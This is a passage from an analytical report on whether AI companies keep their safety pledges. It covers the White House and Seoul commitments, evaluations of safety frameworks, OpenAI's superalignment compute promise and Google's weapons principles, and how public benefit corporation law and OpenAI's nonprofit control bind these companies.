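| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Share information on risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share non-public information with the government |
| Red-team models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
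| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helps citizens understand the technology |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored 0% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored 0% |

The last row has two figures because the paper gives Palantir 0% for weight security in one place and 100% in another. The discrepancy changes the overall average by less than a percentage point.

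The best result makes the companies look somewhat better than they are. The eight companies that make audio or images averaged 84% for marking them, which is still higher than the average for any other pledge. But the pledge did not cover text, so OpenAI got full marks for watermarking while it had a working text watermark that it was not using.

A zero means that the researchers found no public proof, and a company may have done the work without publishing any. Apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies never promised to disclose how they kept their pledges, and they have good reason not to describe their defences against the theft of model weights in detail. However, at least one company publicly met each of the three criteria for weight security, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves. Some pledges also suited their signatories poorly, since several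 of the companies hardly develop their own models.

High scores need to be read as carefully as low ones. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for partnering with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also has no baseline from before the pledges, so it can't show that the pledges changed anything. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the first group's business practices matched the pledges better.

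The researchers excluded leaks and press reports, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves out most evidence of broken promises. OpenAI received the point for advancing safety research even though reporters had found by the cut-off date that it was giving its best-known safety team far too little computing power.

### The promise to publish a framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies pledged to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks by the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Four more companies joined later. This pledge is much easier to check than whether a company has "advanced privacy", because anyone can see whether a framework was published by the deadline.

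Twelve of the 20 companies that pledged to publish a frontier AI safety policy have done so, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six have published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied a stricter standard. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short on Safety Promises* (2025), the group found just after the deadline that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the pledge.

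Sixteen months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had still not published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The promise gave the host governments, Britain and South Korea, no power to penalize either company.

The Seoul text also contains a far more demanding promise. The signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed, and the Future of Life Institute finds that all four have since weakened or dropped their own pledges to pause unilaterally. It is less clear whether they have broken the Seoul promise, because its text allows a company's approach to evolve if the company publishes its reasons,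 as Anthropic did at length. A company can therefore change a threshold it finds inconvenient and still comply with the text, as long as it explains why.

### Grading the text and grading the conduct

In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which examines what 12 safety frameworks commit their companies to. It applies 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Each criterion has its own weight within its group and is scored from 0% to 100%, with "we will" scoring higher than "we may consider".

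Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. A more useful benchmark is 54%, three times the median, which a company would score if it adopted the best existing provision on every criterion.

That company could reach 54% by changing only its document, because the evaluation grades what companies write and takes it at face value. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits. Its draft framework had also named specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. The missing model card did not affect xAI's score of 16%, because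 the evaluation does not grade conduct. Conversely, a careful company with a terse document will score badly.

SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. SaferAI discloses this and publishes its reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether it favoured G42.

The Future of Life Institute's index is meant to cover companies' conduct as well as what they put in writing. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using company documents, test results, other public evidence and a survey. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The table compares the index with the other two assessments.

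| Company | White House pledges (evidence to end of 2024) | Framework text (December 2025) | Safety index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

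The leading companies' scores hardly changed from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), to the new one. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. xAI's score fell much more, from 1.17 to 0.65, although two indicators added in the new edition, on military use and major incidents, may account for part of the fall.

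The index measures how responsible the panel considers a company, not whether the company keeps its promises. DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, and Mistral, which signed them but didn't fulfill them, both failed. One indicator is whether a company's leaders endorsed the October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, a campaign the institute organized. A developer could keep all its promises and still do poorly on that indicator.

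Some of the evidence on companies' conduct is self-reported. In the institute's survey, Anthropic and Meta said they had fully implemented most of the policies and safeguards in their frameworks.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, the month it signed the White House pledges, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work over the next four years. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year.

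*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said the team never received anything close to 20%. Its share came out of the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips in between. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the share at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

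The wording gave OpenAI a partial defence. One source told Kahn that nobody explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team in May 2024. But a company planning a huge increase in year four would be unlikely to disband the team in year one.

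The promise should also have become easier to keep as OpenAI grew, because the 20% referred to the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If its total then grew tenfold over the four years, the pledge would have required only 2% of that total by the end, even under the most demanding interpretation.

The pledge was not binding. Managers could reduce the team's share of chips at any budget meeting, the team could not enforce the pledge, and breaking it carried no serious penalty. The team depended on Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and board member, to argue for its chips. He lost his influence after he voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 and Altman returned within days. Five sources said the team's shortage of chips then got worse, while another said it had existed from the start.

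OpenAI had also made a breach harder to expose. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested equity if they criticized it. Altman said that OpenAI had never used this clause and would remove it, but some of Kahn's sources still feared losing their shares. The consequences for the company were bad publicity and the loss of staff. Besides Sutskever and Leike, at least six safety researchers left within a few months, though not necessarily over computing power.

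### Google's promise not to build weapons

Google made its best-known pledge in June 2018, after thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company helped the US Defense Department analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI Principles listing four kinds of application that the company would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. The principles allowed other work for armed forces, such as cybersecurity and training, and included a warning that Google's approach might change as it learned more.

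On 4 February 2025, Google deleted its whole list of AI applications it had pledged not to pursue. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law, but it doesn't rule out any type of product.

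Google revised its principles before openly taking on the work they had excluded, so it did not breach them. It risked little by doing so, because management had written the principles and could change them without asking anyone, and no customer or regulator had a right to object. Only staff had ever enforced the idea behind the pledge, and they had less power than before. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 urging the company to drop its military contracts, TIME reported, but Google kept the contracts.

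The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026 and began to seek defence partnerships. Each reversal made it more expensive for the remaining companies to stay out of defence work, since a rival would take the contracts.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

When DeepMind's founders sold their London laboratory to Google in 2014, they wanted something firmer than principles, so they asked for an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology. Google agreed. In 2019 the magazine 1843 reported that the two companies had signed an agreement giving the board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind might build. On paper, this was stronger than any other pledge described here. But Google never disclosed who sat on the board, and neither company published the agreement, so outsiders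 could not tell whether the board met or could overrule anyone.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the founders had also spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. They had in mind one that nonprofits use, and argued that a single corporation should not control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks that spring. Hassabis told staff that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Two years later, Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

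Google did not clearly break a promise by refusing independence, because it had agreed only to discuss it. The founders had the most leverage before the sale, when they could still have refused to sign. Afterwards Google owned the shares and covered the losses, which came to £477 million in 2019 alone. If the founders had made a separate legal structure a condition of the sale, Google might have paid less or abandoned the deal, but it could not have delayed the decision for seven years.

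### What the kept promises share

Companies have mostly kept the promises that required little sacrifice. All 16 White House signatories described what their models can do, which also helps advertise those models. A shared technical standard helped the practice of marking AI-generated images spread, and six of the eight companies that make images or audio sit on the steering committee of the body that maintains the standard. Publishing a safety framework takes staff time, but it doesn't use chips or turn customers away. The 20% pledge, the weapons ban and the pledges to pause all required a company to give up something it badly wanted.

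On the three tests, the kept promises were hardly more binding than the others. A company could usually change them on its own, nobody could enforce them, and a breach would have caused embarrassment at most. Companies kept these promises because they had little to gain by breaking them, so a good record on them is weak evidence that a company would keep a promise it had much to gain by breaking.

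Scrutiny seems to help developers keep their pledges. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74% on the White House pledges, against 41% for the other signatories, and all six published the framework they had promised in Seoul. Reporters and researchers watch these six closely, which makes a lapse more embarrassing for the companies. But the six are also large or well funded and can easily spare people to write documents, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

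Companies may also be more likely to keep a pledge when it has a specific recipient. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to show that they shared private information with the US government, and both had signed agreements giving its AI Safety Institute access to their models. The institute would notice if it lost that access, whereas a pledge to "advance privacy" has no specific recipient to notice if it is broken. All these comparisons are biased, however, because outside raters can confirm only what companies make public, which makes promises to publish something look better kept than promises about internal practices.

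Anthropic is the main exception to the rule about cost. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, Claude, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it forfeited the contract. No law required it to refuse, so a company's leaders can sometimes keep to a limit when breaking it would be more profitable. It is harder to know whether the limit is kept once the model is in use. When reporters asked Dario Amodei about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used Claude, but maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

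## What a public benefit corporation's charter requires

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors may let a public purpose outweigh profit without breaching their duties to shareholders. This made it legally safer for them to turn down the Pentagon's contract, though the same law would have protected them if they had accepted it. Delaware introduced PBCs in 2013, and OpenAI's for-profit arm became one in October 2025.

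### The statute step by step

A PBC follows ordinary corporate law except where Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* changes it. Its charter, or certificate of incorporation, must name at least one specific public benefit. This can be any positive effect, or reduction in a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders' own. In practice, the stated benefit can be very broad. Variant notes that Veeva Systems, a software developer, promises to make the industries it serves "more productive", and that the egg producer Vital Farms lists "bringing joy to our customers" among its six benefits.

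Directors must then balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter. The statute doesn't rank or weight these interests. If a chatbot filter costs the company more than it saves, the directors of a PBC may still keep it because it protects outsiders from harm, or they may consider that harm and decide that the shareholders' loss matters more.

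A court would rarely overrule either choice. Directors meet their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not alone create a conflict of interest, so directors can vote for a launch even if they expect it to make them richer. Without a conflict, failing to balance the three interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith, unless the certificate provides otherwise. This matters because Delaware companies can exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

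At least every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement that includes its public benefit objectives, its standards for measuring progress, the relevant facts and an assessment of its success. The board chooses the objectives and standards itself. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or let an outsider check it, and studies that Variant cites found that benefit corporations often neglect such reports.

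A public benefit corporation can give up that status by amending its certificate of incorporation. An older version of the statute, Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), had a section on the votes required for certain amendments and mergers. Delaware has since removed that section, so the amendment needs only a proposal from the board and an ordinary majority of the stock, unless the certificate requires more.

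### Who can enforce the balance

Anthropic's purpose is to benefit humanity, but members of the public can't sue the company for neglecting that purpose. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by a model may be able to sue under other laws, such as those on defective products, but can't ask a court to rule that the directors struck the wrong balance.

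A nonprofit's beneficiaries are better represented than those of a public benefit corporation. In Delaware, the attorney general acts for a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The public benefit corporation statute gives no official that role.

Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, stock worth $2 million is enough if that is less than 2%. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, so 2% of the company was worth about $10 billion. At Anthropic's valuation in February 2026, 2% was worth $7.6 billion. Now that Anthropic is listed, shareholders need only $2 million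 of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price of $83.

A safety charity could therefore gain the right to sue by buying stock, but it would have trouble winning. A shareholder who sues on a company's behalf must generally have owned stock when the directors made the decision, and must also overcome the legal protection for informed and disinterested judgments. According to Variant, a successful suit would bring an order to change course but no money, so few lawyers would take the case for a share of the winnings. An investor could also sue on the grounds that the board had given up too much profit for safety, because the board must balance shareholders' financial interests too.

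Courts have not yet settled how these requirements work. Variant reports that only four listed Delaware PBCs have faced shareholder suits, none of them over the balancing requirement, and that no court has enforced a company's commitment to its public benefit. Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's mission failed in 2026 because he filed it too late.

### A delay, a launch and a takeover bid

Suppose an evaluator finds that a finished model gives useful help with biological weapons, and the board of a public benefit corporation postpones the release for six months, which costs the company $1 billion. The statute clearly permits the delay if the directors have read the evidence, have no conflict of interest, and have made a decision that a sensible person could agree with.

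An ordinary company's board could probably do the same, although a well-known Delaware ruling, *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), seems to suggest otherwise. In 2004, eBay bought 28.4% of the classified advertising site craigslist. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned the rest and kept most of the site free. When eBay began to compete with craigslist, the two men adopted a poison pill, a plan that makes it ruinously expensive for anyone to acquire a large block of shares. This effectively prevented eBay from selling its stake in one piece. Newmark and Buckmaster said they wanted to preserve the site's public-service culture after their deaths.

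The judge admired the wish of craigslist's directors to serve communities but cancelled their poison pill. He ruled that directors of a for-profit company can't use one to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization". He also cancelled a share issue that had reduced eBay's stake, but let stand a change to board elections that kept eBay from choosing a director on its own, as Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010) recounts.

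Variant takes the case to mean that the law will not let an ordinary company's directors put a mission ahead of shareholder returns. That is true of directors who admit to doing so, but the ruling leaves directors a lot of room in everyday decisions. In those, the judge wrote, the court does not question a rational belief that charitable gifts, higher pay or a particular culture will eventually benefit shareholders. Courts examine poison pills more strictly because directors can use them to protect their own positions. Newmark and Buckmaster had made no serious attempt to show that their culture was profitable, but the court did not order them to start charging for more advertisements.

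An ordinary AI company could easily justify the six-month delay in these terms, since a model that helped someone make a weapon would lead to lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Its directors would be in trouble only if they admitted that shareholders would never recover the $1 billion. A PBC's directors could admit this and still delay the release.

Now suppose the PBC's board meets for an hour, reads a ten-page summary of the evaluator's findings and releases the model on schedule. It has probably met its duties too. The directors don't have to explain how much weight they gave to the people a weapon might kill. A court might object if they had never seen the findings or if one of them had a private deal that depended on the launch. But a short discussion of an accurate summary would probably count as informed, and many sensible people would approve of releasing a profitable model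 that rivals are about to match.

Being a public benefit corporation (PBC) makes the most difference when someone offers to buy the company at a high price. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers said the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, refusing would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum. The directors of a PBC could also have weighed the sale's effect on the public. If a careless AI developer offered $100 a share for a PBC and a careful one offered $90, the board could choose the lower bid.

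Gadinis may state the ordinary duty a little too strongly. In a 1990 case about the publisher Time, Delaware's courts accepted that directors could resist a bid partly to protect a distinctive journalistic culture. But the judge in the craigslist case called this "a muted embrace" and insisted that protecting a culture must eventually lead to value for shareholders. It is hard for directors to argue that it will when they are turning down a very generous cash offer.

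A PBC's board is equally free to take the $100. If it refuses, a bidder who can win a majority of the votes may replace the directors, and the new board can then propose dropping the PBC status.

### How purposes change

Anthropic's first certificate, from 2021, committed the company to developing advanced AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced this with "the long term benefit of humanity", according to documents that Willison (2026) describes, and Anthropic kept that purpose when it went public. The newer wording may help a board defend a sacrifice made now for safety later. But the purpose still includes developing advanced AI, so a board that wanted to move quickly could cite it too. Neither version mentions a test, a level of risk or a kind of model that the company may not release.

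OpenAI's wording has attracted more attention. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the missions stated in the nonprofit's annual tax returns. In 2016 the nonprofit wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and in 2022 it added that its AI should do so "safely". The mission in the 2024 return contains neither phrase and is only to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* links the removal of "safely" to OpenAI's change into a business increasingly focused on profit, and notes that the company was facing several lawsuits over the safety of its products.

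The deletion is evidence of OpenAI's priorities when it described itself, but it probably had little legal effect. The tax authorities can use the statement to judge whether the nonprofit deserves its tax exemption, but a tax return does not amend a certificate of incorporation. In October 2025, the month before the return became public, the Delaware Department of Justice still described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of the technology. That month OpenAI agreed to keep the mission in the nonprofit's certificate and to give its new PBC the same mission, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

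xAI, by contrast, abandoned its legal commitment altogether. It registered in Nevada as a standard for-profit company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation a month later. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* quotes its purpose, "to create a material positive impact on society and the environment". xAI ended the status in May 2024, but the Future of Life Institute found that it was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later, in a case against OpenAI. The change became public only in August 2025.

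On paper, Nevada's rules were stricter than Delaware's because they required a yearly assessment and a public report. Variant writes that xAI never published one. Outsiders should have taken the missing report as a warning, but hardly anyone appears to have been checking. To drop its public benefit status, xAI needed only the same shareholder vote that elects the board.

### What permission is worth

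Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) but does not regard the form as enough. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the form makes it "legally permissible" for directors to balance public interests against shareholder value but doesn't make them directly accountable to anyone other than shareholders. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account of how the company designed its trust, likewise describes PBC status as a first step.

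Weiss doubts that even the permission adds much, given the discretion ordinary directors already have. A start-up can also ask its investors to promise not to sue. Investors in Silicon Valley seldom sue founders anyway, because a reputation for doing so would lose them later deals. On this view, becoming a PBC gives a company protection it hardly needed, without giving the public anything it can enforce.

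Weiss's argument is persuasive for start-ups but weaker for a company that has just sold shares to the public. Shareholders who bought Anthropic's stock on Nasdaq have no reputation among founders to protect. If the company delays a model and the price falls, they may argue that the law requires directors to put shareholders first. That claim would be exaggerated in an ordinary company, though a nervous board might give in to it. Directors of a PBC can point to the statute to show that it is wrong.

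Permission therefore helps a board that wants to be careful but is under pressure not to be, because it reduces the risk of being punished for caution. It does not restrain a board that wants to hurry. In terms of the earlier condition for a binding promise, the chance that someone enforces the public benefit remains close to zero, so the corporate form adds almost no penalty for carelessness. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The outcome of that test will depend mostly on who chose the directors.

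Other listed PBCs are a poor guide to how such a test would end. They include the insurer Lemonade, the eyewear company Warby Parker and Veeva, all much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Veeva went public as an ordinary company in 2013 and converted in 2021, so a PBC can be listed on a stock market. But its promise to make its customers' industries more productive rarely conflicts with selling those customers software. The absence of lawsuits over the balance may mean that shareholders were satisfied or that they saw no chance of winning.

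A 2024 study by Jens Dammann, as summarized by Variant, examined the certificates of incorporation of all 19 PBCs then trading on American markets. Only four required more than an ordinary majority to weaken their stated mission. Of the other 15, 13 required a larger majority to change other parts of their certificates, so they evidently knew how to protect a clause.

### Writing a stricter certificate

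The statute sets a minimum, and a company can bind itself more tightly if its founders and investors agree.

| Part of the certificate | What the law requires | What a company can add |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | At least one named benefit, however broad | A measurable rule, such as no release without a named evaluation |
| Balance | Three interests, in no fixed order | A rule that only the purpose counts in certain decisions |
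| Directors' liability | Poor balancing is not disloyal without a conflict of interest | A clause that makes it disloyal |
| Reporting | Every two years, to shareholders, by the board's own standards | Yearly public reports and certification by an outsider |
| Dropping the status | An ordinary vote to amend the certificate | A larger majority, or the consent of a special shareholder |

OpenAI's certificate goes well beyond the minimum because the attorneys general of Delaware and California asked for more before they agreed not to oppose its restructuring. On safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The company must also publish a progress report at least once a year, and it can't change its stated purpose without the nonprofit's written approval. Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the restructuring,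 called the clause on the mission "a critical foundational requirement".

Under this clause, the board could not defend the one-hour meeting by citing revenue from an early launch. But the mission is as broad as Anthropic's purpose, so directors who sincerely believed humanity would benefit from having the model sooner could still easily vote to release it. The clause therefore depends on directors who take the risks seriously, and only OpenAI's nonprofit can appoint them.

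## Control by a nonprofit: OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that appoints the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC). It has no shareholders who could agree to trade its purpose for money, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California can take its directors to court for neglecting that purpose. This should make it a strong mission guardian, meaning a person or body with the power to put a company's mission above its investors' wishes. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days. OpenAI has since restructured its governance under pressure from both attorneys general.

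### How the law ties a charity to its purpose

A charity names its purpose in its certificate of incorporation, and its directors may use its assets only to pursue that purpose. A charity that runs a hospital can sell the building, for example, but it has to get a fair price and spend the money on care for the sick. In return for these limits, the charity is exempt from tax. In *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, Frazier (2025) likens this bargain to a contract between OpenAI and the states of Delaware and California.

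Each state's attorney general enforces the bargain on the public's behalf. California's attorney general can supervise a charity from another state if the charity does business or holds assets in California, according to that office. An attorney general has no money at stake when a company delays a model, unlike the shareholders who can sue a public benefit corporation.

Attorneys general police the charity's own directors. If the charity manages a business itself, an attorney general can examine every major business decision because it is also the charity's decision, but if the charity only elects a company's board, an attorney general can examine little more than how it used its vote. Much of the later argument over OpenAI was about this difference.

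The purpose must also be clear enough to enforce. OpenAI's broad mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Frazier notes that courts in both states may consult a charity's public statements when its purpose is disputed. One such statement is a 2019 remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the goal was to make sure AGI goes well, not necessarily to build it. But Frazier doubts that state attorneys general have the resources and political will to supervise companies of this size, and would prefer a federal charter for frontier developers.

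### The Charter and the capped-profit company

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. The OpenAI Charter of 2018 set out principles on sharing AI's benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. OpenAI wrote that it feared a race late in AGI development "without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

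The promise addresses the problem in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where the leader cuts its precautions because the runner-up would otherwise overtake it. The leader would not have this reason if the runner-up were certain to stop and help. But OpenAI would itself decide whether a rival was close enough to success and careful enough to deserve help, and it has never explained how it would decide.

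By 2019, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would not pay for frontier AI. They set up a for-profit subsidiary in which investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, with everything above the cap going to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first investors, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. The cap reserved the profits of an extraordinary success for the public, but it did little to make investors patient, because until their money had multiplied a hundredfold, they wanted growth as much as any other investor.

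The subsidiary's operating agreement, which every investor accepted, did more for safety. Under this contract, the duty to the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The nonprofit also wholly owned the entity that managed the subsidiary. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition that includes former OpenAI employees, explained in a letter to the two attorneys general that this combination mattered because the contract put the mission first, the nonprofit had the management powers to carry it out, and the attorneys general could act against the nonprofit's directors if they didn't.

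### November 2023

The nonprofit's board had six members in the autumn of 2023: Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. A majority could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

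Investors and executives pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, and Reuters reported that some investors were considering a lawsuit against the board. On Sunday night, the directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group there.

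On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees of jobs, and many had been about to sell shares at a high price. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Its members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Microsoft received a nonvoting observer's seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

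The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman throughout, but that authority gave them no control over the staff or Microsoft. If they had refused to reverse the dismissal, they might have been left running a nonprofit that controlled a company with almost no employees.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. OpenAI has never published the full findings.

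Toner gave examples in a podcast that May. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo, based largely on material from Murati, that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. These accounts fit the finding about trust. They also suggest that safety mattered indirectly, since a board can't oversee safety procedures if it can't rely on what it hears about them.

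The more dramatic explanations for the dismissal remain conjecture. Reuters reported that researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a powerful discovery, but another outlet's source said the directors never received it, and WilmerHale's finding counts against the idea. Jurors in Musk's lawsuit later heard testimony about the dismissal, but according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), they did not get past the first question on the verdict form, which was about timing.

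### The fight over the restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would become a large minority shareholder and fund charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI later said that capping profits had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors. OpenAI did need capital, but a company can raise money without excluding its nonprofit from safety decisions.

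Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. On 5 May 2025, after talks with her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI still rejected much of the criticism. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a reply to a separate group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders, it wrote that they had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

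Despite the promise of control, Not For Private Gain's letter argued that the nonprofit could not protect the mission merely by choosing directors, because a PBC's directors must balance profit against purpose whoever appoints them. If the nonprofit dismissed directors for favouring profit, their successors might feel bound to make the same choice. The argument is somewhat overstated, since directors who care about the mission may lawfully favour it, but the ordinary statute does not require them to.

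The coalition therefore asked the attorneys general to require a certificate of incorporation that put the mission above every other interest. It also asked for the nonprofit to keep at least its existing powers, including the power to fire executives, or for an equally strong and independent means of enforcement. The table draws on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

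| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | In all decisions | No | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's powers | Management of the business | Those of a minority shareholder | Choosing directors and halting releases |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right |
| Promise to stop and assist | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, but outside the certificate |
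| Investors' returns | Capped | Caps not mentioned | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion | 26%, then worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

The coalition won its main demand only on safety and security matters, and it regrets that the clause doesn't clearly cover others, such as lobbying. The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI. Under the old terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all. Even so, the coalition called the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his office had won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

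### What the agreements of October 2025 provide

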